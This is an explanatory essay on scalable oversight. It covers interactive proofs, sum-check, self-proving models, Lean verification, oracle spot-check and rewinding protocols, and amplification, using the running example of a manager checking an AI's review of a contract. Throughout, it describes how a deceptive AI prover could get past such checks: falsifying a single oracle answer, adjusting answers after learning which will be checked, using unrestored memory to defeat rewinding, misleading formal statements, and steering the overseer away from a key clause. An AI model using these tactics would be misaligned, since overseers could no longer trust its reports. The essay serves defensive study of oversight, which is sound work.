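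The program may still compute the wrong linear function. A program that multiplied by 8 instead of 7 would pass every addition test, since its answers are consistent with one another. The overseer needs at least one fact that doesn't come from the program. Warmbrand describes a neighbour test, which in this case would check that the answers for z and z + 1 differ by 7. Devadas and Rubinfeld's tester uses the fact that multiplying by a power of two is easy in binary, much as multiplying by 1,000 is easy in decimal. With about 1,300 random tests, it has at least a 3/4 chance of failing a program that is wrong on at least an eighth of inputs. The number of tests doesn't depend on how many possible inputs there are.

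Randomised questions also make it harder to lie selectively, because each one looks like a random number whether the overseer is testing the source or relying on its answers. But she must ask the questions in separate conversations, because a source that saw both 61 and 58 could work out that she wanted the answer for 3 and add one to its first reply.

These checks are possible because of a property Warmbrand calls random self-reducibility, which means that the overseer can easily compute the answer to her question from the answers to random questions. Warmbrand lists multiplication of whole numbers, matrices and polynomials among the problems with this property. Contract law doesn't appear to have it, since the manager can't combine her contract with a random one, ask about the combination and then work out the answer for hers.

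### Proof by questioning

In the mid-1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover before deciding whether to accept the prover's claim. László Babai independently introduced a similar system. A clear example concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, but they are not isomorphic.

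If two large graphs are isomorphic, a prover can demonstrate this by giving the relabelling that turns one into the other. It is much less obvious how to prove that they aren't isomorphic. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found an interactive proof for this case, which Boston University's *Lecture Notes 22* date to 1987. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels, shows the prover the result, and asks which graph it came from.

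If the graphs are different, a strong enough prover can always tell which one the verifier shuffled. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so a prover that falsely claims they differ can only guess, however strong it is. It will answer 20 such questions correctly with probability 1/2²⁰. The verifier never has to compare the graphs herself, because she knows each answer from her own coin toss.

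Blum and Kannan used the same questions in a program checker. When a program reports that two graphs are not isomorphic, the checker runs the program on shuffled copies of both and tests whether its answers distinguish copies of one graph from copies of the other.

All of this requires the coin to be secret. Lecture notes from the University of Washington explain that if the verifier's questions involve no randomness, the prover can work out the whole conversation beforehand and write it down. The verifier could then read the transcript instead, so predictable questions let her verify no more than a written proof would. A manager's natural follow-up questions about a contract are probably quite predictable.

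A weak verifier can check a very wide range of claims by asking random questions. Adi Shamir proved that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the problems for which a prover can convince a randomised verifier whose running time grows only polynomially (as a fixed power) with the size of the question. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially, however long that takes.

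One direction of the proof is easy. A computer with enough time can try every possible sequence of messages from the prover, reusing the same memory for each, and see whether any would convince the verifier. The other direction turns a claim about a computation into a claim about a polynomial. The sum-check protocol illustrates the technique. For example, a prover might claim that the values of g(x, y) = x + 2xy, over the four combinations in which x and y are each 0 or 1, add up to 5, when the true total is 4.

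1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The true formula, 4x, gives 0 + 4 = 4, which would expose the prover. It therefore sends a false one, such as 5x.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 7. The prover must now defend 35 as the total for x = 7, when the true total is 28.
3. The verifier asks for the formula in y for x = 7. The true one, 7 + 14y, adds up to 28, so the prover sends another false one, 7 + 21y, which adds up to 35.
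4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 4. The prover's formula gives 91, but she calculates g(7, 4) herself, gets 63, and rejects the claim.

The prover's error has grown from 1 to 7 to 28. An audience member at the talk recorded in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) compared such a prover to Pinocchio, because the verifier can force it into bigger and bigger lies. With these false formulas, the prover would have escaped detection only if the verifier had happened to pick 0 for x or y.

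The verifier could have added up the four values herself when there were two variables, but 100 variables give more than 10³⁰ values. Even then, she needs only 100 rounds and one calculation with the formula. If no variable appears to a higher power than the third, and she picks each random number from a billion possibilities, the probability that she will accept a false claim is at most 300 in a billion. The same audience member pointed out that, if White can always win at chess, an interactive proof could convince someone of this even if they had no idea how to win.

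The theorem is less useful to an overseer in practice than it seems, because the honest prover may need far more computing power than any AI has. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, therefore study proofs in which the prover, like the verifier, must run in polynomial time. They also point out that the classical results require a precise mathematical description of the computation, so those results don't carry over directly to computations that rely on human judgment.

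### When a true claim fails

A sound check rarely accepts a false claim, even when the prover is mistaken or deceptive. But it is complete, meaning it reliably accepts true claims, only if the prover gives the right replies. Suppose two graphs are different, but an AI can identify which one was shuffled only 95% of the time. If the verifier runs 20 rounds and rejects the claim after a single wrong reply, she will reject this true claim about 64% of the time.

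She could instead accept 16 or more right replies out of 20. The AI would then pass 99.7% of the time, but a prover that was only guessing would pass about 0.6% of the time instead of once in a million. She can recover soundness by asking more questions, because the AI's 95% accuracy is well above the 50% a guesser would get. If the AI could do no better than guess, asking more questions would not help it pass, even though its claim was true. A failed check is therefore weaker evidence against the claim than it may seem.

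The overseer may also reject a correct answer because of her own slips. If she has a 1% chance of slipping in each of the 20 rounds of Freivalds' check, and any slip makes the two columns differ, she will reject 18% of correct products. With five rounds, she will reject only 5%, but a wrong product could pass up to one time in 32. Zhang and colleagues analyse this trade-off for human verifiers who get tired. In their example, which assumes particular levels of mental effort, a person meets her targets for both kinds of error with five random checks, but not by multiplying the matrices directly with the same effort.

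### AI systems that prove their answers

An AI developer can train a model to pass a check of this kind. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, describe a student, Bob, whose AI says that the answer to an algebra question is 42. Bob has read that the AI scores 90% on average on algebra benchmarks, but he wants to know whether this particular answer is correct. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove to a fixed verification algorithm that the answer is correct. People write the algorithm by hand and prove mathematically that it is sound.

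The verifier's soundness is guaranteed for every question and every model, but the model's ability to convince the verifier is guaranteed only on average over some range of questions. If the model convinces the verifier on 95% of questions, and the soundness error is 1%, the model must be right on at least 94%. When the verifier rejects an answer, Bob can ask again or find a better model. But he shouldn't ask too many times, because if every answer were wrong and each had a 1% chance of passing, 50 attempts would give a 39% chance that at least one passed.

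As a demonstration, Amit and colleagues trained a model to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. For example, a model could output 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, along with the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. A verifier can confirm that 18 divides both numbers. Any other number that divides both must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger.

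One of the paper's two training methods rewards the model, called the prover, when the verifier accepts its proof. Amit and colleagues say that other researchers have since widely adopted a form of this method, known as reinforcement learning from verifiable reward. Unlike a human rater, a sound verifier seldom rewards a wrong answer that only looks right. A verifier that is itself a trained model doesn't give this protection if the prover can learn to exploit its mistakes.

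Mathematics now offers the strongest examples of people verifying AI work that they could not have done themselves. In July 2026 Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, about a counterexample found with the AI model Fable. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn each point into another. It held that if a certain determinant built from the map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

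Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Someone who has the map can calculate the determinant, then show that the map has no inverse by finding two points that it sends to the same place. This takes differentiation and arithmetic, and the result doesn't depend on what produced the map.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are harder to check by hand. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of this statement, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that computing the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to plus, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications, while computing the determinant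 does not. No single example could establish this, because the claim is about every possible way of doing the calculation.

Both companies also released versions for Lean, a proof checker. Lean rejects a proof unless every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An overseer who can't follow the argument can still run the checker. Unless the checker has a bug, a wrong proof can't pass, however persuasive the AI is in conversation. Whether a correct answer passes still depends on the AI, which has to find the proof and write out every step.

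The checker establishes that the formal statement is true, but somebody must still make sure that it matches what people meant. Zhang and colleagues note this risk for a system that turns informal proofs into formal ones. Lean's natural numbers, for example, have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0. If an AI used them to state that a firm's income minus its costs is never negative, the statement would be trivially true even if the firm was losing money. The checker would accept the proof whether the AI had made a mistake or chosen the wording to mislead.

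The statement of VP ≠ VNP and its definitions are much shorter than the proof, and many experts know what they should contain. The manager is worse off, because somebody would have to translate her ninety-page contract into formal statements before an AI could prove anything about it. If Schedule 4 removes the cap on the firm's liability and the translation leaves that out, the AI could correctly prove from the translation that the liability is capped.

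### Is evaluation easier than generation?

In his 2023 talk, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many domains. A spectator can see who is winning a match without being able to play, and a customer can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. Leike also cited the common belief that NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, is larger than P, the class of problems that are easy to solve. The AI results in mathematics strongly support his argument, since Lean can check a proof that people had failed to find for decades.

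Leike acknowledged some exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is really yours. A member of the audience replied that digital signatures work the other way, because anyone can verify one but only the owner of the secret key can make one. Software has exceptions too. Any programmer can write a few lines of code, but it may be extremely hard to tell whether the code will ever stop running.

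Leike's main example is a large codebase written by an AI. If a second AI points to a bug and gives an input that triggers it, a person can confirm the bug far more easily than she could have found it. But this helps only with claims that a flaw exists. If the second AI reports no bugs, there may be no such input to try, and the person must still decide whether to trust the report. The NP comparison has the same limit, because an easy way to check a solution doesn't provide an easy way to check that no solution exists. Interactive and formal proofs can sometimes make it possible to check that something doesn't exist, but only for claims precise enough to state mathematically.

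Leike also claimed that alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, is easier to evaluate than to produce. If it weren't, he argued, people would struggle to explain good ideas to others, who would have to wait until they had the same ideas themselves. This is an argument for completeness, because it concerns whether researchers can recognise good ideas. An overseer also needs soundness, and people who recognise good ideas may still accept bad ones that look just as good. Leike conceded that an AI would have an incentive to produce proposals with flaws that people would struggle to find, and called knowing when to trust it a core difficulty.

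Leike proposed a way to measure part of the problem. Researchers take a real answer, have a person or an AI add a subtle flaw, and show evaluators either the original or the altered version at random. The share of flawed answers that evaluators accept estimates how often wrong answers pass, and therefore how much confidence a passed check justifies. An audience member objected that evaluators might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of the flaws, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent. The estimate also covers only the kinds of flaw that a person or an AI knew how to add.

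## Checking answers that depend on human judgment

Classical checks like Freivalds' algorithm can't handle questions such as whether a penalty for late delivery is fair, because there is no definition of fairness that a computer could apply. A lawyer can still read the clause and give an opinion, and other lawyers may well agree with it.

In the sum-check protocol, the prover's claim was only about the values of g(x, y) when x and y are 0 or 1, but the verifier showed it was false by calculating g(7, 4). Suppose that x is 1 if a contract includes a late-delivery penalty, y is 1 if it excuses delays caused by strikes, and g is 1 if a lawyer would call the contract fair. The lawyer can judge all four possible contracts, but there is no contract in which x is 7 and y is 4, so the verifier can't carry out the protocol's last step.

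### Treating a person as an oracle

Computer scientists deal with this by treating the lawyer as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. The AI's task becomes an ordinary computation that sometimes asks the oracle a question and uses the reply. An oracle can also represent a large database such as the web. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines the oracle as a fixed function, so the same question always gets the same reply regardless of earlier questions, though real lawyers are less consistent.

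A theorem about proofs relativizes if it holds for every oracle that the prover and verifier might share. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute as claiming that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The reason is that human judgment acts as an oracle, which an overseer can query but can't rewrite as a polynomial. The claim seems too strong for mathematics and some software, where Lean can check an answer without relying on human judgment. It is more plausible for the manager's contract and for most of what people ask chatbots.

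Shamir's theorem that IP equals PSPACE doesn't relativize, but the corresponding theorem for debate does. However, debate needs a second strong system and assumes that one of the two is truthful.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that no system of short proofs from a single prover can cover every computation that consults a random oracle, which gives a random answer to each new question and repeats that answer if asked again. This holds even if the proofs only have to be secure against provers with limited computing power.

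Chen and colleagues explain the intuition. Suppose the AI asks the oracle 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. A dishonest AI can change the result by falsifying any one answer. The answers follow no pattern, so the overseer can't use the other 999 to work out which one is false. If she checked 60 answers at random, she would miss it 94% of the time. To be confident of catching it, she would have to check nearly all of them, and by then she could have worked out the result without the AI.

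The theorem rules out a method that works for every computation and every oracle. Human judgments follow patterns, so the theorem doesn't show that questions about contracts can't be checked.

### Spot-checking a robust computation

A single wrong answer changes whether the number of yeses is even, but many results are less sensitive to the oracle's errors. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, suppose the AI asks 1,000 short questions about how the contract treats the firm, and reports that the contract is favourable if more than half of the answers are favourable. If 620 are, at least 120 answers would have to be wrong to change the result, so the computation is robust with ε equal to 11.9%.

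When later questions depend on earlier answers, an answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually asked. For example, the AI might first ask whether clause 31 is ambiguous and choose its follow-up questions based on the answer. A single false answer there could lead to 999 follow-ups that the AI answers correctly but would never have asked if the first answer had been correct. If this changed the result, the computation wouldn't be robust, however many questions it included.

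When a computation is robust, the overseer can check a random sample of the answers. If a false result needs more than 5% of them to be wrong, each check has less than a 95% chance of missing, and the chance that 60 checks all miss is less than

$$(1-0.05)^{60}\approx 0.046$$

With 90 checks, it is less than 1%. These figures are the same whether the AI asked the oracle 1,000 questions or a million.

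But the AI must fix all its answers before it learns which ones the overseer will check. Otherwise it could wait for her to choose 60 questions, answer those as the lawyer would, and make up the rest. It could simply send her the whole list first, but she may not have time to process a million entries. Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol for robust computations avoids this:

1. The AI runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
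2. It sends the overseer a short fingerprint of this list, which it calculates with a cryptographic tool called a hash tree. It can't change an entry afterwards without her noticing, unless it can break the cryptography.
3. It proves that it has a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result. This step takes the recorded answers as given and doesn't involve the oracle, so a classical protocol is enough.
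4. The overseer picks 2/ε entries at random. The AI reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint. She puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects the result if any answer differs.

Without the third step, the AI could record 1,000 correct answers and then announce the wrong total. In the fourth step, if ε is 5%, the overseer checks the answers to 40 questions. If just over 5% of all the answers were wrong, these checks would miss every wrong one about 13% of the time. The overseer can reduce that chance by repeating the protocol.

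A second version uses no cryptography, so it is secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power. But the overseer must do more work. Her running time grows with the size of the computation, and the number of questions she asks the oracle grows with the number of stages at which later questions depend on earlier answers.

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for oracles that behave like a low-degree polynomial. Such an oracle has answers for inputs like 7 and 4, so a false entry would show up at almost every point, and the overseer needs to ask only one question, at a random point. Standard methods can convert a database into this form, but there is no obvious way to convert human judgment, such as a lawyer's.

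### Restoring the model to a saved state

Relying on cryptography to oversee an AI is risky because the AI might be better at breaking it than anyone else. Guan and colleagues point to recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are. If those results hold, they also lead to a subexponential algorithm for the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on. The results don't include an attack on hash trees, but they make it harder to be sure that nobody will find one.

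Guan and colleagues replace the fingerprint with saving and restoring the model's complete state, which an overseer can't do with a human witness. Once the AI has finished its computation, the overseer saves its state and asks for its answer to question 212. She then restores the saved state and asks for its answer to question 845. The AI has no memory of the first request, so its reply can depend only on the saved state and on question 845. This has the same effect as having the AI write down all its answers in advance, because it can't adjust one answer in light of the others.

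This approach keeps the guarantee against provers with unlimited computing power but removes most of the work. The overseer needs a number of oracle questions proportional to 1/ε, even if later questions depend on earlier answers. After she processes a description of the computation once, her running time barely depends on the computation's size.

The guarantee fails if the AI has any memory that the overseer doesn't restore, such as a file it can write to or another agent it can message. The manager uses her AI through a company's website, where she can open a new conversation but can't confirm that nothing carries over from the last one. The method suits a developer better, because a developer can run the model on a virtual machine or on hardware it controls.

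Guan and colleagues tried their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit from six of an image's pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation gave the classifier many random sets of six pixels from the same image and reported whether more than half of its guesses were a particular digit. As the number of guesses rose from 256 to 2²⁶ (about 67 million), the median number that the overseer had to check stayed between 74 and 80. Checking that many kept the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion.

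So few checks were enough because the results were very robust. In a typical case, about 30% of the guesses would have had to be wrong to change the result. If 5% had been enough to change it, the same certainty would have taken about 550 checks, and at 1% it would have taken about 2,800. It also helped that the experiment used only images that were fairly robust at the smallest size. The overseer did less work because the prover did more, taking about 60 times as long at the larger sizes as it would have taken just to count the votes.

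Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the overseer didn't need a prover for this task. To find out whether most of the guesses were a 5, she could have sampled about as many guesses herself. The protocol is useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers, or uses them to choose its next questions. The computation in this experiment did neither, and the experiment involved no human judges.

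### When the overseer makes mistakes

Chen and Guan and their colleagues treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition and assume that the verifier never slips. Zhang and colleagues study a human verifier who does. Their guarantees depend on two numbers for each check. One is q, the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly. The other is c, the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every check that she gets wrong passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

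$$\bar q = 1-c\,(1-q)$$

Suppose that a check has an even chance of exposing a false claim, that the manager carries it out correctly 95% of the time, and that an honest AI replies adequately 99% of the time. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 52.5%, and a true claim with probability at least 94%. If she rejects the claim after a single failure, the guarantees are:

| Checks the claim must pass | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
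|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 83% |
| 5 | 4% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 54% |

If the manager wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 70% of true ones, she needs exactly five checks. If she raises the second target to 80% and keeps the 5% limit, no number of checks guarantees both. She would need to become more careful, find a stronger check or use an AI that gives better replies.

She doesn't have to fix the number of checks in advance. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, she starts with a score of 1 and divides it by q̄ after each passed check, which here multiplies it by about 1.9. She accepts the claim when the score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of ever accepting a false claim to one in 20, even if the AI adapts its replies. If she runs out of time first, she rejects the claim. The score doesn't account for how likely the claim was to begin with, so it isn't the odds that the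 claim is true.

The AI's replies may also influence what she asks next. A deceptive AI could use them to lead her away from Schedule 4. But if she asked only questions from a random list, she couldn't follow up on anything suspicious she noticed. Zhang and colleagues let her mix random checks with questions she chooses, as long as she decides beforehand how often to make a random check. If she makes one half the time, and her other questions expose nothing, the claim must pass 12 checks instead of five to keep false acceptances under 4%. A true claim would then be guaranteed only a 48% chance of passing all 12.

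A person with limited time can also choose between one large check and several small ones. Suppose the manager has five hours. A full review of the contract, done correctly, would certainly expose a false claim, but she tends to lose track of the clauses and does it correctly only 60% of the time, so up to 40% of false claims could pass. She could instead spend an hour on each of five small checks. If each check, done correctly, has an even chance of exposing a false claim, and she does each one correctly 97% of the time, at most 3.6% of false claims would pass. At least 86% of true claims would pass if the AI always replied adequately.

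This works only if the small checks are much easier. If the manager still had to keep the whole contract in mind for each check, she might do each one correctly only 80% of the time. Up to 7.8% of false claims could then pass all five checks, and as few as 33% of true claims might pass.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a manager reading a contract, and the guarantees are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. The accuracy figure must also hold after any reply the AI might give, including one designed to confuse her. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on two sets of difficult exam questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, but they used a second language model in place of the human verifier. Answers that the verifier accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the verifier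 rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover was told to defend.

### When people are wrong in the same way

A person's careless mistakes may vary from one check to the next, but Recchia and colleagues note that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. For example, lawyers might consistently underestimate the danger of clauses that use familiar wording. An overseer who compares the AI's answers with a lawyer's learns whether they match the lawyer's opinion, which may be wrong.

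Robustness can protect against some of this. Suppose a result stays correct when up to 5% of the judgments are wrong, and the lawyer is wrong on 2% of the questions. The result can be false only if more than 5% of the AI's answers are wrong. The lawyer's mistakes can hide at most two percentage points of these, so she would disagree with more than 3% of the AI's answers. The overseer then needs 99 random checks instead of 60 to have less than a 5% chance of missing every disagreement. But if the lawyer is wrong on more than 5% of the questions, the AI's answers could match her opinions exactly and still give a false result, and no number of checks would reveal it.

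This method also penalises an AI for being right when the lawyer is wrong. An AI that answered every question correctly would disagree with the lawyer on 2% of them, and 99 checks would find at least one disagreement 86% of the time. To pass reliably, the AI would have to predict the lawyer's mistakes and repeat them, as the evaluation simulator of Friedl and colleagues does. If the overseer tolerated a few disagreements, she would need more than 2,000 checks to distinguish, with 95% reliability, a list that differs from the lawyer's opinions by 2% from one that differs by just over 3%.

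*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) applies a similar idea to debate. The paper assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of the questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. In the modified protocol, a sufficiently capable debater can win only with an argument that would survive errors in that fraction of the human judgments. The researcher Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone could set ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can test, but testing them requires correct answers to compare people's answers with, and there aren't any for many of the relevant questions.

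The same problem affects all these protocols, because a record on clauses that courts have already interpreted may not carry over to new ones, whether the record is a lawyer's or an AI's. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research contains many "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They expect AI systems doing this research to make errors that nobody detects, even if the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone.

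Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate and other existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence, such as the opinions of lawyers who all learned the same rule of thumb.

### How realistic robustness is

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could overturn wouldn't mean much. This is a good reason to want robust results, but many important questions don't have them. In their leading example, an AI writes a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If one passage out of 1,000 is wrong, a prover can hide it by falsifying a single judgment. The manager has the same problem, because one schedule at the back is enough to expose her firm to unlimited liability.

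Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces the effect of occasional mistakes but doesn't protect against a dishonest prover. Suppose 11 lawyers judge each of the 1,000 passages and all of them would object to the bad one. The prover can hide it by falsifying six of the 11,000 answers, or about 0.05%. With one lawyer per passage, it would have to falsify 0.1%, so the extra opinions make the computation less robust. The overseer would need about 4,300 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six false answers.

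Questions about averages and majorities are more promising, and an overseer can sometimes make them robust herself. To check whether more than half of 1,000 judgments are favourable, she could require the AI to list at least 600 favourable ones. If 500 or fewer were favourable, at least 100 entries would be false, so a few dozen random checks would probably expose one. If 550 were favourable, an honest AI couldn't list 600, and she would get no answer.

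*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes the same kind of trade. It relies on a debate protocol that requires stability, meaning small changes in the probabilities fed into a computation don't much affect the result. If a question lacks stability, the protocol returns no answer, so the overseer loses a useful answer but doesn't accept a false one. An overseer who wrongly assumes that a computation is robust in Chen and colleagues' sense lacks this protection, because a false result could then depend on so few wrong answers that her sample misses them.

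She may also find it hard to test the assumption. Guan and colleagues could calculate exactly how robust each of their results was, but only because they had all of the classifier's guesses. An overseer who had all of the lawyer's judgments wouldn't need the protocol. Chen and colleagues say that researchers still have to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough.

All these protocols for robust computations also assume that somebody has already written down the computation, including which questions to put to the oracle and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when the overseer has no such description because nobody knows how to perform the task. The manager is nearly in that position. A lawyer could answer short questions about her contract, but someone would first have to work out which questions together settle whether the firm's liability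 is limited.

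## Dividing a hard question into parts the overseer can judge

Someone who doesn't know which questions would settle a matter can still ask a few smaller ones that look useful, then reassess once she has the answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned this approach into a training method called iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They had in mind tasks such as finding the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, much like the manager's problem with her contract.

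### Amplification on one contract

Suppose an overseer wants to train a model to say whether a contract exposes a firm to unlimited liability. One round of amplification goes like this:

1. She splits the question into smaller ones. Which clauses cap the firm's liability? Does anything elsewhere remove a cap? Could that happen to this firm?
2. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions. She takes these replies on trust.
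3. She combines the replies into an answer to the original question. This is her own work, unless she asked a copy of the model which questions to put, in which case she also takes it on trust that the list is complete.
4. The model trains on her answer and learns to produce it directly from the question. The steps in between are not part of what it learns, so it may later reach its answers in some quite different way.

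At first the model answers at random, so the overseer has to ignore it and answer easy questions alone. The model learns to copy those answers. She can then ask it easy questions while she works on slightly harder ones, and it learns to copy her answers to those too. The model can keep learning as long as the overseer and several copies of it together answer a little better than one copy does. If every question splits into three, after six rounds an answer rests on 729 small questions, which is more than the overseer would want to read.

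To save the overseer time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines replies. It then produces the training examples in her place, and she also accepts its work without checking it.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Their models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. The method needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and whenever it asked about a basic fact, it automatically got the right answer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can usefully split real questions.

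*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar method called recursive reward modelling, in which the overseer rates work instead of producing it. To review the contract, she might first train an assistant to list every clause that mentions liability, and rate the lists herself. She could then train a second system to find exceptions to those clauses, and use the first assistant's list to rate its work. A third system would write the whole review, which she would rate with the second system's help. She takes the first assistant's list on trust when she rates the second system, so when she rates the third, she trusts the second directly and the first indirectly.

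The method assumes that evaluating work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, and they hope to fix this by asking for an explanation along with the answer. They also say that the overseer does a smaller share of the work at each level and leaves more of the details to the systems once she trusts them.

If no assistant evaluates part of the output, such as the schedules at the back of the contract, training gives the new system no incentive to get that part right. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to evaluate and another point out what it omits. This seems sensible, but the overseer must then rely on the agents to tell it whether the list is complete.

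### How errors add up

Suppose a review depends on 100 steps, all of them necessary, and the AI gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are right is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

For the whole review to be right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.95% of the time. Establishing that would take about 6,000 checked answers with no errors, by the rule of thumb for clean records.

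Errors can also grow from one training round to the next. If a model gets 99.9% of the smallest questions right, and every larger question needs three right replies, then after six rounds only about 48% of its answers are right, unless the overseer catches some of the mistakes. In Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, accuracy fell with each extra level because one right answer required several right replies from the level below, but the loss stayed small. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether mistakes grow or training can dampen them.

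Asking the AI the same question more than once corrects some errors. If the overseer puts each step to the AI three times and takes the majority answer, independent errors fall from 1% to about 0.03% per step, and the whole review is right 97% of the time. But if the AI repeats half of its errors every time it is asked, the majority answer is wrong on those steps, and the review is right only about 60% of the time.

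Random spot-checks help little, because a single wrong step spoils the result. The overseer gains more from steps she can check reliably, such as a sum she can redo or a quotation she can look up. If she checked 90 of the 100 steps this way, only ten would remain uncertain, and the whole review would be right about 90% of the time.

William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument in pieces when none of them sees the whole. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with short quotations. A second expert added quotations as counterevidence. Each judge then estimated how likely it was that a single step was valid, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

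The method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, but the researchers chose the pass mark afterwards to fit the data. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance, so the arguments helped. But judges gave widely different estimates for the same step, and the result depended heavily on how the researchers pooled them. Accuracy was 69% with the best-fitting pooling rule, and 59% and 55% with two others.

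Judges who accepted a false claim had usually overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. In one case, the argument showed that a film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread despite a ban. It didn't show that the reviewer was glad the film's *political statement* was spreading, which was the claim. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so they had no way to point out the gap. The manager's review has the same kind of flaw if it quotes clause 31 accurately but leaves out Schedule 4.

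### Knowing what the system knew

To judge an action properly, an overseer must be able to learn everything the system knew that was relevant to it. Paul Christiano calls the problem of making this possible the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states it more formally. An agent takes an action *y* and receives as its reward the overseer's estimate of how good *y* is. The agent does best by taking the action that really is best, unless it can predict an error in the overseer's estimate, in which case it may do better by exploiting the error.

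The overseer can fail at this even if she is more intelligent than the agent. A songwriter who copies a tune from a forgotten record knows it isn't original, but a much better musician who has never heard the record may still praise it as original. Seeing everything the agent sees isn't always enough either, because the overseer may not understand it.

The overseer could refuse to approve anything she doesn't understand. Christiano has described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. Refusing is safer, but always refusing gives up much of what the AI could do for her. He also told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that people may not have a good way to opt out, because nothing else may be as efficient as handing the work to AI.

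Another proposal, from Christiano, sets the agent's reward to the overseer's rating of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation was. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that the two parts conflict when a good explanation would lower the rating. An AI that mentioned Schedule 4 would get more reward for its explanation but a lower rating for its action.

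Christiano's name for what the overseer needs is universality. Roughly, she is universal with respect to a system if her beliefs already take account of everything the system believes. Suppose she gives a claim H the probability *x* and the system gives it *y*. An outsider who knows both numbers should then go with hers:

$$P(H\mid \text{overseer says }x,\ \text{system believes }y)=x$$

This has the same form as Ned Hall's condition for deferring to an expert, except that the overseer is the expert. She may know what the system believes and have a good reason to think it wrong.

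The demand is strong because it covers every belief one could reasonably attribute to the system, including any it can't put into words. A model trained on a million contracts may have something like an experienced lawyer's hunch that a certain phrase tends to cause problems. The overseer needs that hunch or something equally good, even on matters she never thought to ask about.

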